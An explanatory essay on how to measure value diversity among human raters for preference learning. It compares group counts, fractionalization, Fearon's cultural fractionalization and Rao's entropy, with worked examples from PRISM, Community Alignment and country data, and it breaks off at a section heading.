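# Measuring value diversity among human raters for preference learning

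## What does it mean for a rater pool to be diverse in values?

Preference learning trains AI models on human judgements of which outputs are better. Developers use it late in training to turn a language model that can continue any text into an assistant that behaves in a particular way. It affects, for example, how the assistant handles requests for advice, whether it takes sides on abortion, and how much it hedges. The people who supply the judgements are called raters, and a dataset's raters form its rater pool.

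Raters differ in what they value, and some of those differences affect the model trained on their preferences. Publishers of preference datasets therefore have reason to describe their raters. The usual description is demographic and gives the number of raters, the number of countries they come from, and their ages. These figures are easy to produce and compare, but it is much less clear that they track how much the raters' values differ.

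### How ratings become a model's behaviour

Preference learning starts with a prompt and two or more candidate responses. A rater picks the one they prefer or gives each a score. Developers use many such judgements to fit a reward model, which assigns a number to any response, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which response raters will prefer. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form of that prediction. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is σ(β·Δr), where Δr is A's reward minus B's, σ is the logistic function (it turns any number into a probability) and β is a constant for how sharply choices follow the gap. The developers then train the language model to write responses that earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut, applies the same formula to the language model itself, without a separate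 reward model.

Changing the raters can change what a language model learns, even if the prompt, responses and algorithm stay the same. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. One response offers comfort from the user's faith, and a secular one points out that healing takes time. Suppose 95 of 100 raters prefer the secular response. With β set to 1, the reward gap that best fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 95/5, about 2.9, and training pushes the model strongly towards the secular response. If the raters split 50 to 50, the gap is zero. At 60 to 40 it is only 0.4, but a model that simply maximises reward will still give the secular response every time, so the 40 raters who prefer the religious response never get it. The fitted gap is the same whether 60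 raters firmly prefer one response and 40 the other, or all 100 are unsure and each choose the secular response 60% of the time.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with real raters. The researchers drew small groups at random from their American and British participants, let each group choose its favourite among 21 existing language models, and measured how well the choice suited everyone else. Smaller groups more often chose a model that the wider population liked less. Groups of 100 American men chose worse for the American sample as a whole than mixed groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white Americans did slightly better than mixed groups on the overall average, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. The experiment did not train any models, so applying its results to training is an inference.

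Imai and colleagues trained a small Llama model with DPO, once on PRISM and once on Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset. They then measured how strongly each trained model favoured the responses preferred by raters at each education level. The results for education groups with few raters tended to fall below the average. Imai and colleagues attribute this to frequent comparisons dominating the training updates. Each test set held 425 comparisons, so a group that supplies 1% of the data would contribute about four, which makes the lowest values unreliable. But there is reason to expect this mechanism even without the experiment, because training averages over comparisons.

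Whether a developer should want a pool with diverse values depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference learning. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence about something, or have authority of their own because they represent a population. Random and representative selection matters most for raters in the third role, because their authority depends on it. Checks that reward agreement between raters make sense when there is a fact or a house standard to converge on, but the paper argues that they are inappropriate when the raters represent a population. A company that wants one fixed policy applied consistently has little use for value diversity in its pool. Measuring that diversity becomes a problem when the pool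 is supposed to represent people outside it.

### Identity, values and disagreement

Raters can differ in identity (such as nationality, age, gender or religion), in values (what they care about), and in the ratings they give the same output. Discussions of "diverse" raters often switch between these kinds of difference, though each can occur without the other two.

Raters can differ in identity and still have nearly uniform values. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and asked them to choose among responses written to lean towards different values. The values came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found two main dimensions in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values,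 and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. In all five countries, a substantial share of participants fell into each of the four quadrants that these dimensions form. A recruiter could therefore pick a Brazilian student, an Indian engineer, a retired French teacher, an Italian and an American, all from the same quadrant, and they would mostly agree on prompts that touch those values.

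Suppose two American men of the same age, ethnicity and education differ in their values. One puts faith and family duty first, and the other puts personal freedom first. Both are shown four responses to the message about loss. If all four are secular, the first man cannot express his preference. Both men may choose the kindest response, so their ratings would match even though their values differ. Sets this narrow do occur in practice. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from language models in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets contained even one response that leaned traditional.

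Instructions can also hide raters' values. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, call guidelines prescriptive if they fix a single meaning for a term such as "helpful", and descriptive if they leave the meaning to the rater. For WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that searched the web, the developers gave raters a video and detailed instructions "to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible". Raters who follow such instructions will tend to agree even if their values differ.

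People who share a background and values can also disagree because one of them misreads the task or clicks the wrong button. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, class such cases as annotation error and distinguish them from legitimate disagreement, which they call human label variation. Raters may also use scales differently. PRISM participants scored responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and two people with the same opinion of a response may have scored it 70 and 85.

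Xu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. The remaining cases may not all reflect differences in values. Xu and colleagues' category of legitimate disagreement includes ambiguous tasks as well as subjective judgement, and a rater may simply like short answers.

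An index of value diversity should measure value disagreement, meaning differences between raters' judgements that come from what they care about rather than from error or different readings of the task. The amount of disagreement depends on the question. PRISM participants rated how important various traits of a language model were to them, on a scale from 0 to 100. For factuality, fluency and helpfulness, the averages were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. For alignment with values, the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. Because the same 1,500 people nearly agreed about some traits but differed widely about another, no single number can describe their diversity for every purpose.

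### What PRISM and Community Alignment report

Early preference datasets had narrow rater pools. In the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic published in 2022, 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied over 80% of the judgements. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues deliberately sought a broader pool, recruiting 1,500 English speakers in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model. Of these, 1,396 went on to hold conversations, typically six: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer. The researchers used samples of about 300 for Britain and the United States, matched to the census on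 age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to balance the regions of the world.

Participants were born in 75 countries and live in 38. These numbers differ because some participants have moved. Nineteen were born in Nigeria, for example, but none live there. Counting countries doesn't show whether those nineteen bring Nigerian values to the pool or the values of the places where they now live. It also doesn't show how participants are distributed among countries. The United States and Britain account for 42% of participants by birth and 48% by residence, while the 51 least represented birth countries together account for about 12%, an average of between three and four people each. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the pool skews towards white, Western and educated participants.

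Community Alignment has fewer countries than PRISM and more people in each. Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 raters in the same five countries as their survey and collected 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. To avoid sets of near-identical responses, they prompted a model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values. They also had at least ten raters judge responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which helps in measuring disagreement. In PRISM, participants write their own prompts, so two people rarely rate the same output.

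The recruiters tried to match the population of AI users in each country on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but did not succeed. Raters over 55 struggled with the software, and everyone needed some English because the instructions were in English. In India, 69% of raters were men. After a second round of recruitment, Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education. In every country, more than 70% of the subset had a post-secondary qualification.

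The study also recorded political orientation but did not match raters on it. In the full American sample, 32.8% of raters lean left and 16.8% lean right, compared with 33.7% and 14.5% in the balanced American subset. Balancing the demographics left the political tilt in place and, if anything, made it slightly worse. Political orientation is only a rough proxy for values, but it is surely closer to them than age or gender is.

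### Group count and fractionalization

The simplest summary of a pool is its group count, the number of groups present regardless of their size. PRISM's count of countries would rise from 75 to 76 whether it added one person from a new country or a hundred.

Fractionalization, F, takes account of size. It is the probability that two people drawn at random from the pool belong to different groups. If group i makes up a share pᵢ of the pool, the chance that both draws land in that group is pᵢ². Adding these up over all groups gives the chance that the two people match, and F is what remains:

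F = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Two pools with the same number of groups can have very different values of F. A pool with two groups whose shares are 0.95 and 0.05 has F = 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 0.095, while a pool split 0.5 and 0.5 has F = 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50. If the groups are the raters who prefer the secular response and those who prefer the religious one, these are the pools from the example about loss, with reward gaps of about 2.9 and zero. Unlike the group count, F reflects this difference, which matters for training. For n groups, F has a maximum of 1 − 1/n, reached when the groups are equal in size, so it cannot exceed 0.50 for two groups or 0.80 for five.

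The shares can be counted by rater or by comparison, and training depends on the shares of comparisons. The two can differ because some raters do more than others. In Community Alignment, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

The demographic counts that Kirk and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues publish are enough to work out F for both pools, leaving aside participants who declined to answer:

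| Pool and grouping | Group count | Share of largest group | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, country of birth | 75 | 23% | about 0.90 |
| PRISM, region of birth | 10 | 23% | 0.84 |
| PRISM, religion | 11 | 53% | 0.60 |
| PRISM, ethnicity | 8 | 69% | 0.51 |
| Community Alignment, country | 5 | 33% | 0.78 |

PRISM has fifteen times as many nationalities as Community Alignment, but their F scores are close, at 0.90 and 0.78. A pool split equally among ten countries would also score 0.90. The PRISM rows all describe the same people, yet F ranges from 0.51 to 0.90 depending on which label the analyst picks, and the formula can't be used to choose between labels.

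F also depends on where the lines between groups are drawn. The table treats "agnostic" and "non-religious" as separate religious groups, as PRISM's own coding does. Merging them lowers F for religion from 0.60 to 0.55, even though no rater's views have changed. This happens because F treats an agnostic and a non-religious person as just as different as a Christian and a non-religious person. F would equal the share of rater pairs who disagree only if everyone agreed with their own group and disagreed with every other group, which isn't true of any real pool.

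Similarity-discounted indices relax half of this assumption. They assign each pair of groups a similarity score between 0 and 1 and give more similar pairs less weight. Does that make the index a better measure of value disagreement?

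## How does an index discount groups that resemble each other?

A Dane and a Norwegian would normally add less to a similarity-discounted index than a Dane and a Nigerian. The formulas for such indices come from linguistics.

### Greenberg's A and B

The linguist Joseph Greenberg proposed an index of each kind, A and B, in a 1956 paper on measuring a region's linguistic diversity. *Global Linguistic Diversity* (Essfors, 2025) gives both formulas in modern notation. A is F with languages as the groups. For B, Greenberg assigned every pair of languages a resemblance factor between 0 and 1, then subtracted from 1 the expected resemblance between the languages of two randomly drawn speakers. B reduces to A when each language has a resemblance of 1 to itself and 0 to every other language.

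Essfors compares a city split evenly between Swedish, Danish and Norwegian with one split evenly between English, Mandarin and Swahili. Index A is 0.67 for both cities. Index B is lower for the Scandinavian city, and how much lower depends on the resemblance factors, which Greenberg suggested getting from lists of basic vocabulary.

Civico (2025), in *Measuring Linguistic Diversity*, notes that A equals the Gini-Simpson index in ecology and one minus the Herfindahl index of concentration in economics. Civico also lists the simplifications behind A, two of which matter for raters: each person belongs to exactly one group, and all differences between groups count equally. B lets some differences count more than others but still puts each person in one group, so a rater with two nationalities has to be counted under only one of them.

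### Fearon's cultural fractionalization

Greenberg's indices concern whether people can talk to each other. Nearly fifty years later, the political scientist James Fearon took up B for a different purpose. Economists and political scientists were using ethnic fractionalization to explain slow growth and civil war, often on the theory that ethnic groups want different things from government. *A Generalized Index of Fractionalization* argues that population shares alone can hardly capture how far people's preferences diverge. In *Ethnic Structure and Cultural Diversity around the World*, Fearon (2003) built a discounted index and suggested it for theories in which groups matter because their preferences differ, which is close to the reason for measuring a rater pool's diversity.

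Fearon listed 820 ethnic groups in 160 countries, each at least 1% of its country's population, and defined cultural fractionalization as

C = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ rᵢⱼ

pᵢ is group i's share of the population, so pᵢpⱼ is the probability that the first person drawn comes from group i and the second from group j. The similarity rᵢⱼ measures how much those two groups have in common, on a scale from 0 to 1. The double sum covers every ordered pair of groups, so two different groups appear twice. It also pairs each group with itself, where r is 1 and the term is pᵢ², as in F. The sum is the expected similarity of the two people, and C is 1 minus the sum.

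The formula can also be written in terms of F. Two people come from the same group with probability 1 − F, and then their similarity is 1. They come from different groups with probability F, and then their similarity is on average some number r̄. The expected similarity is therefore (1 − F) + F × r̄, which gives

C = F × (1 − r̄)

C can never exceed F, because r̄ cannot be negative. The two are equal when all the groups are wholly dissimilar.

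Fearon needed a similarity for every pair of groups in every country, and used language as a stand-in for culture. Linguists arrange languages in trees, with a family at the top and finer branches below. Greek is Indo-European and Turkish is Altaic, so they share no level at all. Belarusian, Russian and Ukrainian share three: Indo-European, Slavic and the East Slavic branch. Polish shares only the first two with them. Fearon turned this into a similarity with the formula

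r = ((l − 1)/(m − 1))^a

where l is the level at which two languages diverge and m is the highest number of common classifications in the data, which was 14. Languages that diverge at level l share l − 1 levels. Fearon set the exponent a to 1/2, which means taking a square root. With a = 1, similarity would rise in a straight line.

| Levels shared | Example | r with a = 1/2 | r with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
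| 0 | Greek and Turkish | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Dutch and French | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 2 | Polish and Russian | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Belarusian and Russian | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 8 | Most of Tanzania's languages | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 13 | The same language | 1 | 1 |

The square root makes the function concave, so each further shared level adds less to the similarity. The first adds 0.28, the third 0.09 and the last 0.04. Fearon chose this shape because an early split in the tree probably goes with a larger cultural difference than a late one. For example, speakers of a Bantu and an Indo-European language will usually differ more than speakers of an East Slavic and a West Slavic one. This is a fair argument for some exponent below 1, but not for 1/2 in particular, which Fearon presents only as a choice that fits.

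The Tanzanian row shows a weakness in the method. Fearon describes Belarusians, Russians and Ukrainians as "quite similar in terms of religion, language, and customs", yet their similarity is only 0.48, while most of Tanzania's groups get 0.78 with each other. This is because linguists have divided the large African families into many levels and the Slavic tree has few, so two Slavic languages cannot share eight levels however close they are. Tanzania has 23 groups, more than any other country on Fearon's list, but if all of them had a similarity of 0.78 with each other, its C could not exceed 0.22. Fearon calls such results for African countries plausible but arguable.

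### Belarus and Cyprus

Fearon introduces the index with two countries that have nearly the same F. Belarus is 78% Belarusian, 13% Russian, 4% Polish and 3% Ukrainian. The squares of these shares add up to 0.628, so F is 0.37. Cyprus is 78% Greek and 18% Turkish, and its F is 0.36. But three of the four groups in Belarus speak East Slavic languages and the fourth speaks another Slavic language, whereas Greeks and Turks differ in language family, religion and customs.

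For Belarus, the possible draws are these:

| The two people drawn | Probability | r | Contribution to expected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 0.628 | 1 | 0.628 |
| Two different East Slavic groups | 0.257 | 0.480 | 0.124 |
| A Pole and an East Slav | 0.075 | 0.392 | 0.029 |
| At least one person from the unlisted 2% | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.781 |

C is 1 − 0.781, or about 0.22. In Cyprus the similarity between the two groups is 0, so the index discounts nothing and C stays at 0.36.

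Belarus's score drops from 0.37 to 0.22, but Fearon places the country at about the 40th percentile on both indices. Its rank holds because most countries contain groups with related languages, so most scores fall. Cyprus, whose score did not change, rises from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. A value of C is therefore informative mainly in comparison with other values calculated from the same similarities.

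Raising a from 1/2 to 1 lowers the similarity between East Slavic groups from 0.48 to 0.23, and between Poles and the others from 0.39 to 0.15. C for Belarus rises to 0.30, and the gap between Belarus and Cyprus shrinks from 0.14 to 0.06, even though the group sizes and the language tree are unchanged. Changing the exponent can also reverse a ranking. A country split evenly between two East Slavic peoples would score 0.26 with a = 1/2, well below Cyprus, and 0.38 with a = 1, slightly above it. Anyone who reports C for a rater pool should report it under more than one reasonable similarity function.

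The last row before the total covers the 2% of people missing from the listed shares. The calculation reproduces Fearon's figures only if they are assumed to resemble nobody, including each other. That 2% contributes 0.04 of the 0.22. If the four listed groups are scaled up to 100%, F falls to 0.35 and C to 0.19. The same problem arises in rater pools when participants decline to state their religion or ethnicity. Leaving them out and treating them as unlike everyone else are both assumptions, and the choice affects a low score more than a high one.

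### How much the discount changes across countries

Belarus and Cyprus are a hand-picked pair. Fearon also compared regional averages:

| Region | Countries | Mean F | Mean C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 21 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 23 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 19 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 31 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
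| Asia | 22 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 43 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| World | 159 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Latin America and Eastern Europe have the same average F, but Latin America's C is a third lower. Fearon attributes this mainly to the many countries where the "white" and "mestizo" groups both speak Spanish. Latin America is about as homogeneous as the West when measured by C.

Across all countries, the correlation between C and F is 0.76, so the two share about 58% of their variation. Fearon concludes that F is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for C. That seems right for a statistical study of 159 countries, where errors in individual cases partly cancel out. F is less reliable for comparing two rater pools, because with a correlation of 0.76, C and F could rank many pairs in opposite orders.

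These figures come from Fearon's working paper of January 2003 and are not exact to the second decimal. The paper gives the world average of F as 0.47, 0.48 and 0.49 in different places. Fearon's list had grown from 820 groups to 822 by the time the work appeared in a journal, so the final averages may differ slightly. QoG's *Cultural Diversity*, an entry in the Quality of Government data collection, still provides the index for about 150 countries. It assumes that each country's value is constant from 1946 to 2025, although the shares come from the early 1990s and populations change.

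Essfors found larger changes with newer data on 4,565 languages, measuring the similarity of two languages by how closely 40 basic words match. The results are effective numbers, or how many equally common, completely dissimilar languages would give the same score. The formula is 1/(1 − A) for A and 1/(1 − B) for B. Vanuatu comes first on A with 37 effective languages but is not in the top ten on B. Cameroon leads on B with 6.1, down from 18.4 on A. Papua New Guinea, which has 689 languages in the data, falls from 12.0 on A to 4.9 on B, but rises from tenth place to second because other countries fall further.

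*Linguistic Diversity and Redistribution* (Desmet, Weber and Ortuño-Ortín, 2009) tested whether the discount helps an index predict the share of national income that governments redistribute, which should be lower where people feel less sympathy for each other. Greenberg's B, which applies the discount, had a statistically significant relationship with redistribution in virtually every version of the analysis, while F, which doesn't apply it, had none. An increase of one standard deviation in B was associated with about one percentage point less redistribution, compared with an average of 9.5% of GDP.

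This is evidence that the similarities contain information that group shares lack. But it comes from comparisons between countries, and countries with distant languages may differ from others in ways the analysis did not capture. Redistribution is also not the same as disagreement in values. Desmet and colleagues also report an opposing view from the economists José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol, who hold that the distinction between "we" and "you" matters more in ethnic conflict than the distance between the groups. If so, discounting could make an index of conflict worse. The objection is weaker for raters who work alone and never meet, because the reward model depends on which responses they prefer, and two groups can dislike each other and still prefer the same ones.

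### Applying the formula to rater pools

For raters, r should describe how similar the values of two groups are. It could be estimated from language trees or from surveys of values. Suppose 1 − r is the probability that a member of one group and a member of another disagree about a response, and that members of the same group never disagree. Then C is the probability that two raters drawn at random from the pool disagree.

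Suppose one developer recruits equally from four neighbouring countries, and any two of them have a similarity in values of 0.9. A second developer recruits equally from two countries with a similarity of 0.2. Two raters drawn at random from the first pool come from the same country a quarter of the time and from different countries three quarters of the time, so their expected similarity is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925. In the second pool it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.

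| Pool | Group count | F | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal groups, r = 0.9 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Two equal groups, r = 0.2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The first pool is more diverse by group count and by F, but the second is more than five times as diverse by C. This reversal also occurs with less extreme similarities. With r = 0.2 in the second pool, the first pool has the lower C whenever the similarity between its groups is above 0.47.

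Discounting for similarity can also reverse the order of real populations. Desmet and colleagues compare Andorra, where roughly half the people speak Catalan and half Spanish, with Belgium, where about 60% speak Dutch and 40% French. F is higher for Andorra (0.50) than for Belgium (0.48), although Andorra's two languages are more alike. Catalan, Spanish and French are all Romance languages, while Dutch is Germanic. Under Fearon's formula, Dutch and French share one level of the language tree, so Belgium's C is 0.35. Catalan and Spanish share at least two, so Andorra's C is at most 0.30.

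The same could happen to PRISM and Community Alignment, whose F scores by country are about 0.90 and 0.78. If raters from different countries in Community Alignment have an average similarity of 0.50, its C is 0.39. PRISM's C is lower than that if its raters from different countries have an average similarity above 0.57. About one in ten of PRISM's cross-country pairs consists of an American and a Briton, who probably have more in common than an American and an Indian. But PRISM also includes many pairs from less similar countries, so the fact that its raters were born in 75 countries doesn't determine which pool has the higher C.

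### Rao's quadratic entropy

Ecologists use the same index to describe communities of species. Eguchi (2026), in *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity*, defines Rao's quadratic entropy, named after the statistician C. R. Rao, as the expected dissimilarity of two individuals drawn at random:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Setting the dissimilarity d to 1 − r in Q gives C, because the products pᵢpⱼ add up to 1. Q becomes F if every pair of different species has a dissimilarity of 1.

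Eguchi also shows that if each species has a position on a scale and dissimilarity is the squared distance between positions, Q is twice the variance. An index of this family therefore measures how spread out a population is, and adding people near the middle can reduce it.

In a pool split evenly between two groups with nothing in common, F and C are both 0.50. If a third group is added midway between them, with a similarity of 0.5 to each, and all three are made equal in size, F rises to 0.67 but C falls to 0.44. Any share given to the middle group lowers C below 0.50. Desmet and colleagues note that, in general, the index can reach its maximum when a group is absent, even if that group differs from all the others. Some ecologists call it a "weak" diversity index for this reason.

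Whether this is a defect depends on the use. C correctly measures how much two random raters are likely to disagree, since people in the middle are closer to everyone else. But it is a poor measure of how many distinct viewpoints a pool covers. The group count is better for that, if each group has its own viewpoint.

### Splitting a group in two

Often, though, the groups do not have distinct viewpoints, and counting them then produces an error that better data cannot fix. Suppose a group with share p is divided into two identical halves. In F, the term p² becomes 2 × (p/2)² = p²/2, so F rises by p²/2. In C, the two halves have a similarity of 1 with each other, so the four ordered pairs of halves contribute 4 × (p/2)² = p², as before. Each half also has the same similarity to every other group as the original group did, so those terms have the same total and C does not change.

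If a census divided the Belarusians in Belarus into easterners and westerners, with 39% of the population in each group, F would rise from 0.37 to 0.68, but C would still be 0.22. A pool of people with exactly the same values, sorted into 100 equal groups, has a group count of 100 and an F of 0.99, but a C of 0.

The splitting argument is the strongest formal argument against the group count and F because it does not depend on what any rater thinks. Relabelling people cannot change their values, so a measure of value diversity should give the same result before and after. The group count and F both fail this test, whatever the population. Other objections to counting groups depend on facts, such as whether people from different countries agree more than expected or whether a pool has too few people from some countries, and better data might show that these problems are small. The splitting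 argument also matters in practice, because whoever publishes a dataset also chooses the labels.

Fearon ran into this problem when compiling the list of ethnic groups. Soviet ethnographers in the early 1960s treated Somalia as a single people with one language and religion. After the civil war of the 1990s, an analyst could just as plausibly divide it into clans and then cite it as evidence that ethnic diversity causes war. Somalia's C is low however the population is divided, because the clans share a language. Fearon says that in such cases the index "in effect makes a principled decision".

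The discount also helps when groups are similar but not identical. Desmet and colleagues observe that as the distance between two groups approaches zero, the index approaches the value it would have if they were merged. Their example is Venetian, which one analyst may treat as a language and another as a dialect of Italian. With F, the analyst must choose a distance of either 1 or 0. A discounted index allows a small distance, so listing Venetian separately changes the index only slightly.

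Among PRISM's religious groups, merging agnostic and non-religious participants lowered F by 0.05. If those two groups have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, merging them lowers C from 0.555 to 0.55, only a tenth as much.

In practice F may be less fragile than the argument suggests. Fearon compared F scores from the new list with scores from the Soviet list, which defined groups mainly by language. Across 135 countries the correlation was 0.75, although the two lists often divided populations into very different groups. But in North Africa and the Middle East it was only 0.22, partly because Fearon separated religious groups that the Soviet list combined as Arabs, and partly because the number of foreign workers in the Gulf states had grown since the 1960s. Analysts who follow similar conventions will tend to get similar values of F, but publishers of preference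 datasets may not follow similar conventions.

C protects against arbitrary labels only if the similarities are right. If an analyst gave the two halves of the Belarusian population a similarity of 0.5 when they are identical, C would rise from 0.22 to 0.37. Similarities can also be too high. Hutus and Tutsis in Burundi both speak Kirundi, so a similarity based on language treats them as one group and gives the country a C close to 0, even though they are separate groups in Fearon's own list. A publisher who can't raise C by inventing new labels could still raise it by choosing low similarities, so the similarities should be based on evidence about the raters' values.

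## How is the similarity between two groups of raters measured?

Researchers can estimate how similar two groups' values are from the languages they speak, their countries' positions on a map of the world's values, their compatriots' survey answers, the raters' own answers to a questionnaire, or how often the groups agree about the same responses. Sources later in this list are generally closer to the judgements that train a model, but cost more to collect. Each source also requires a rule for converting the evidence into a number between 0 and 1, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the evidence.

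### Language and ancestry

Fearon's formula gives the similarity between any two raters using only their first languages. A developer can also use genetic distances between populations, dividing each distance by the largest and subtracting the result from 1 to get a similarity. The argument for both measures is that peoples who separated recently have had less time to develop different customs.

*Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to doubt both linguistic and genetic distance. Americans, Australians, Britons and Canadians mostly speak English, so a language tree barely separates them. Hong Kong is about forty times closer to China than to Britain genetically, but its culture resembles both. The paper also compares countries' linguistic distance from the United States with their distance from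 it in survey answers. The correlation was 0.14 with language trees and −0.17 with word lists, and neither was distinguishable from zero. For genetic distance, the correlation was about 0.2 for distances from the United States and 0.38 for distances from China. Language did help Desmet and colleagues predict redistribution, but these are poor results for a stand-in for values.

### The Inglehart-Welzel map

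The Inglehart-Welzel map reduces each country's answers to the World Values Survey to two coordinates. Interviewers put about 250 questions to representative national samples, and the map uses a small selection of them. *World Value Survey Data* describes building the map from ten variables, including how far people think homosexuality and abortion can be justified, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and how proud they are of their nationality. Analysts run a factor analysis, which finds sets of questions whose answers rise and fall together from country to country and replaces each set with one score. They then apply varimax rotation, which turns the axes so that each question counts mainly towards one of them.

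Inglehart and Welzel (2005) describe the two resulting axes in *Exploring the Unknown*. On the vertical axis, traditional societies stress ties between parents and children, deference to authority and absolute moral standards. They reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide, and are highly patriotic. Secular-rational societies have the opposite preferences. On the horizontal axis, survival values emphasize security and go with low trust in other people, little tolerance of foreigners or homosexuals, and a belief that children should learn hard work rather than imagination. Self-expression values are the reverse. In an earlier analysis by Inglehart, two such dimensions accounted for over half of the differences between countries on more than twenty variables, so the map leaves out a good deal of the variation.

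Inglehart and Welzel also tried to explain countries' positions on the two axes. Cultural heritage alone explains 56% of the variation between countries on the vertical axis, and economic factors alone explain 33%. Economic factors explain 76% of the variation on the horizontal axis, and adding heritage raises the figure only to 79%. Similarity on the horizontal axis is therefore hard to separate from similarity in wealth. A developer who recruits in five rich countries should expect raters who are fairly close together on that axis, even if the countries have different religious histories.

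According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), countries' populations become more secular and self-expressive as they grow richer and better educated, but the countries' positions relative to each other have been "astoundingly stable" since the early 1980s. Since similarity depends on relative positions, an old wave of the survey may still give usable results.

A developer needs only a rater's country to place the rater on the map, but that country can be ambiguous, as it is for PRISM's nineteen Nigerian-born participants. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) prefer the country of longest residence or of birth to the current country of residence, because a recent immigrant may not have adopted local values. They consider nationality less reliable than country of birth, because people with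 two passports may report whichever nationality earns more on a crowd-work platform. Under these rules, the nineteen PRISM participants count as Nigerian.

The simplest way to turn positions into similarities is to set r = 1 for two countries in the same cultural zone and r = 0 otherwise. This produces F with zones as the groups, so we still have to decide where to draw the boundaries between groups. The Institute for Futures Studies, in *World Values Survey*, warns that the published maps are hand-drawn and approximate. Saakyan and colleagues point out that the "Latin America" zone includes the Philippines. For some analyses they use the four quadrants instead, which puts the Confucian and Orthodox European zones together.

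Measuring the distance between two countries' scores avoids the sharp boundaries between quadrants. Two countries with the same vertical score and horizontal scores of 0.1 and −0.1 fall in different quadrants but are only 0.2 apart. With r = 1 − d/4, where d is the distance and 4 is a chosen maximum, their similarity is 0.95. Two countries at (0.1, 0.1) and (2, 1.5) share a quadrant but are 2.36 apart, so their similarity is 0.41.

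### Comparing whole distributions of answers

The map compares national averages, so it can't distinguish a population of moderates from one divided between two extremes. If everyone in one country gives abortion a 5, and another country is split evenly between 1s and 9s, the averages are the same. Muthukrishna and colleagues give a real example from Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, national scores first based on surveys of IBM staff. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on individualism, but Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values.

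The alternative that Muthukrishna and colleagues propose is cultural FST, adapted from a measure of how far two populations have diverged genetically. They put survey questions in the place of positions on the genome and answers in the place of gene variants. For one question,

FST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

H_T is the probability that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and H_g is the same probability for two people drawn from one of the populations. Both are calculated as F, with people grouped by their answers.

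Suppose two populations of equal size answer a yes-or-no question about abortion, and 70% of one and 30% of the other say yes. In the combined population half say yes, so H_T is 0.50. Within each population, H_g is 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42. FST is therefore (0.50 − 0.42)/0.50 = 0.16, and taking r as 1 − FST gives a similarity of 0.84. The similarity is this high despite the opposite majorities because FST measures only the share of disagreement that comes from mixing the populations, and two people chosen at random from the same population already disagree 42% of the time.

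Muthukrishna and colleagues combined the results for many questions, using answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. Some populations choose extreme answers more readily than others, whatever the question, so they merged answers on the same side, such as "very important" and "rather important". This makes a country that mildly favours something look the same as one that strongly favours it.

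To use published cultural distances, a developer again needs only each rater's country, provided the survey covers it. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* assigned international students on an American MBA programme their home nation's cultural distance from the United States, but had to leave out 23 students whose home nations had no published distance. The published distances also become outdated. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* recalculated them with data up to the 2017 wave, but kept the older figures for countries missing from the newer data.

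*Machine Learning Culture* instead trains a classifier to guess which of two countries a respondent comes from. The more often it guesses correctly, the further apart the countries are. With equal samples from each country, 50% accuracy is chance and could count as r = 1, while 100% could count as r = 0. But many small differences can add up to near-perfect accuracy, so this measure may put r near 0 even for two countries whose people would agree about most things. FST therefore seems better for predicting disagreement between raters.

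### Treating a country as a culture

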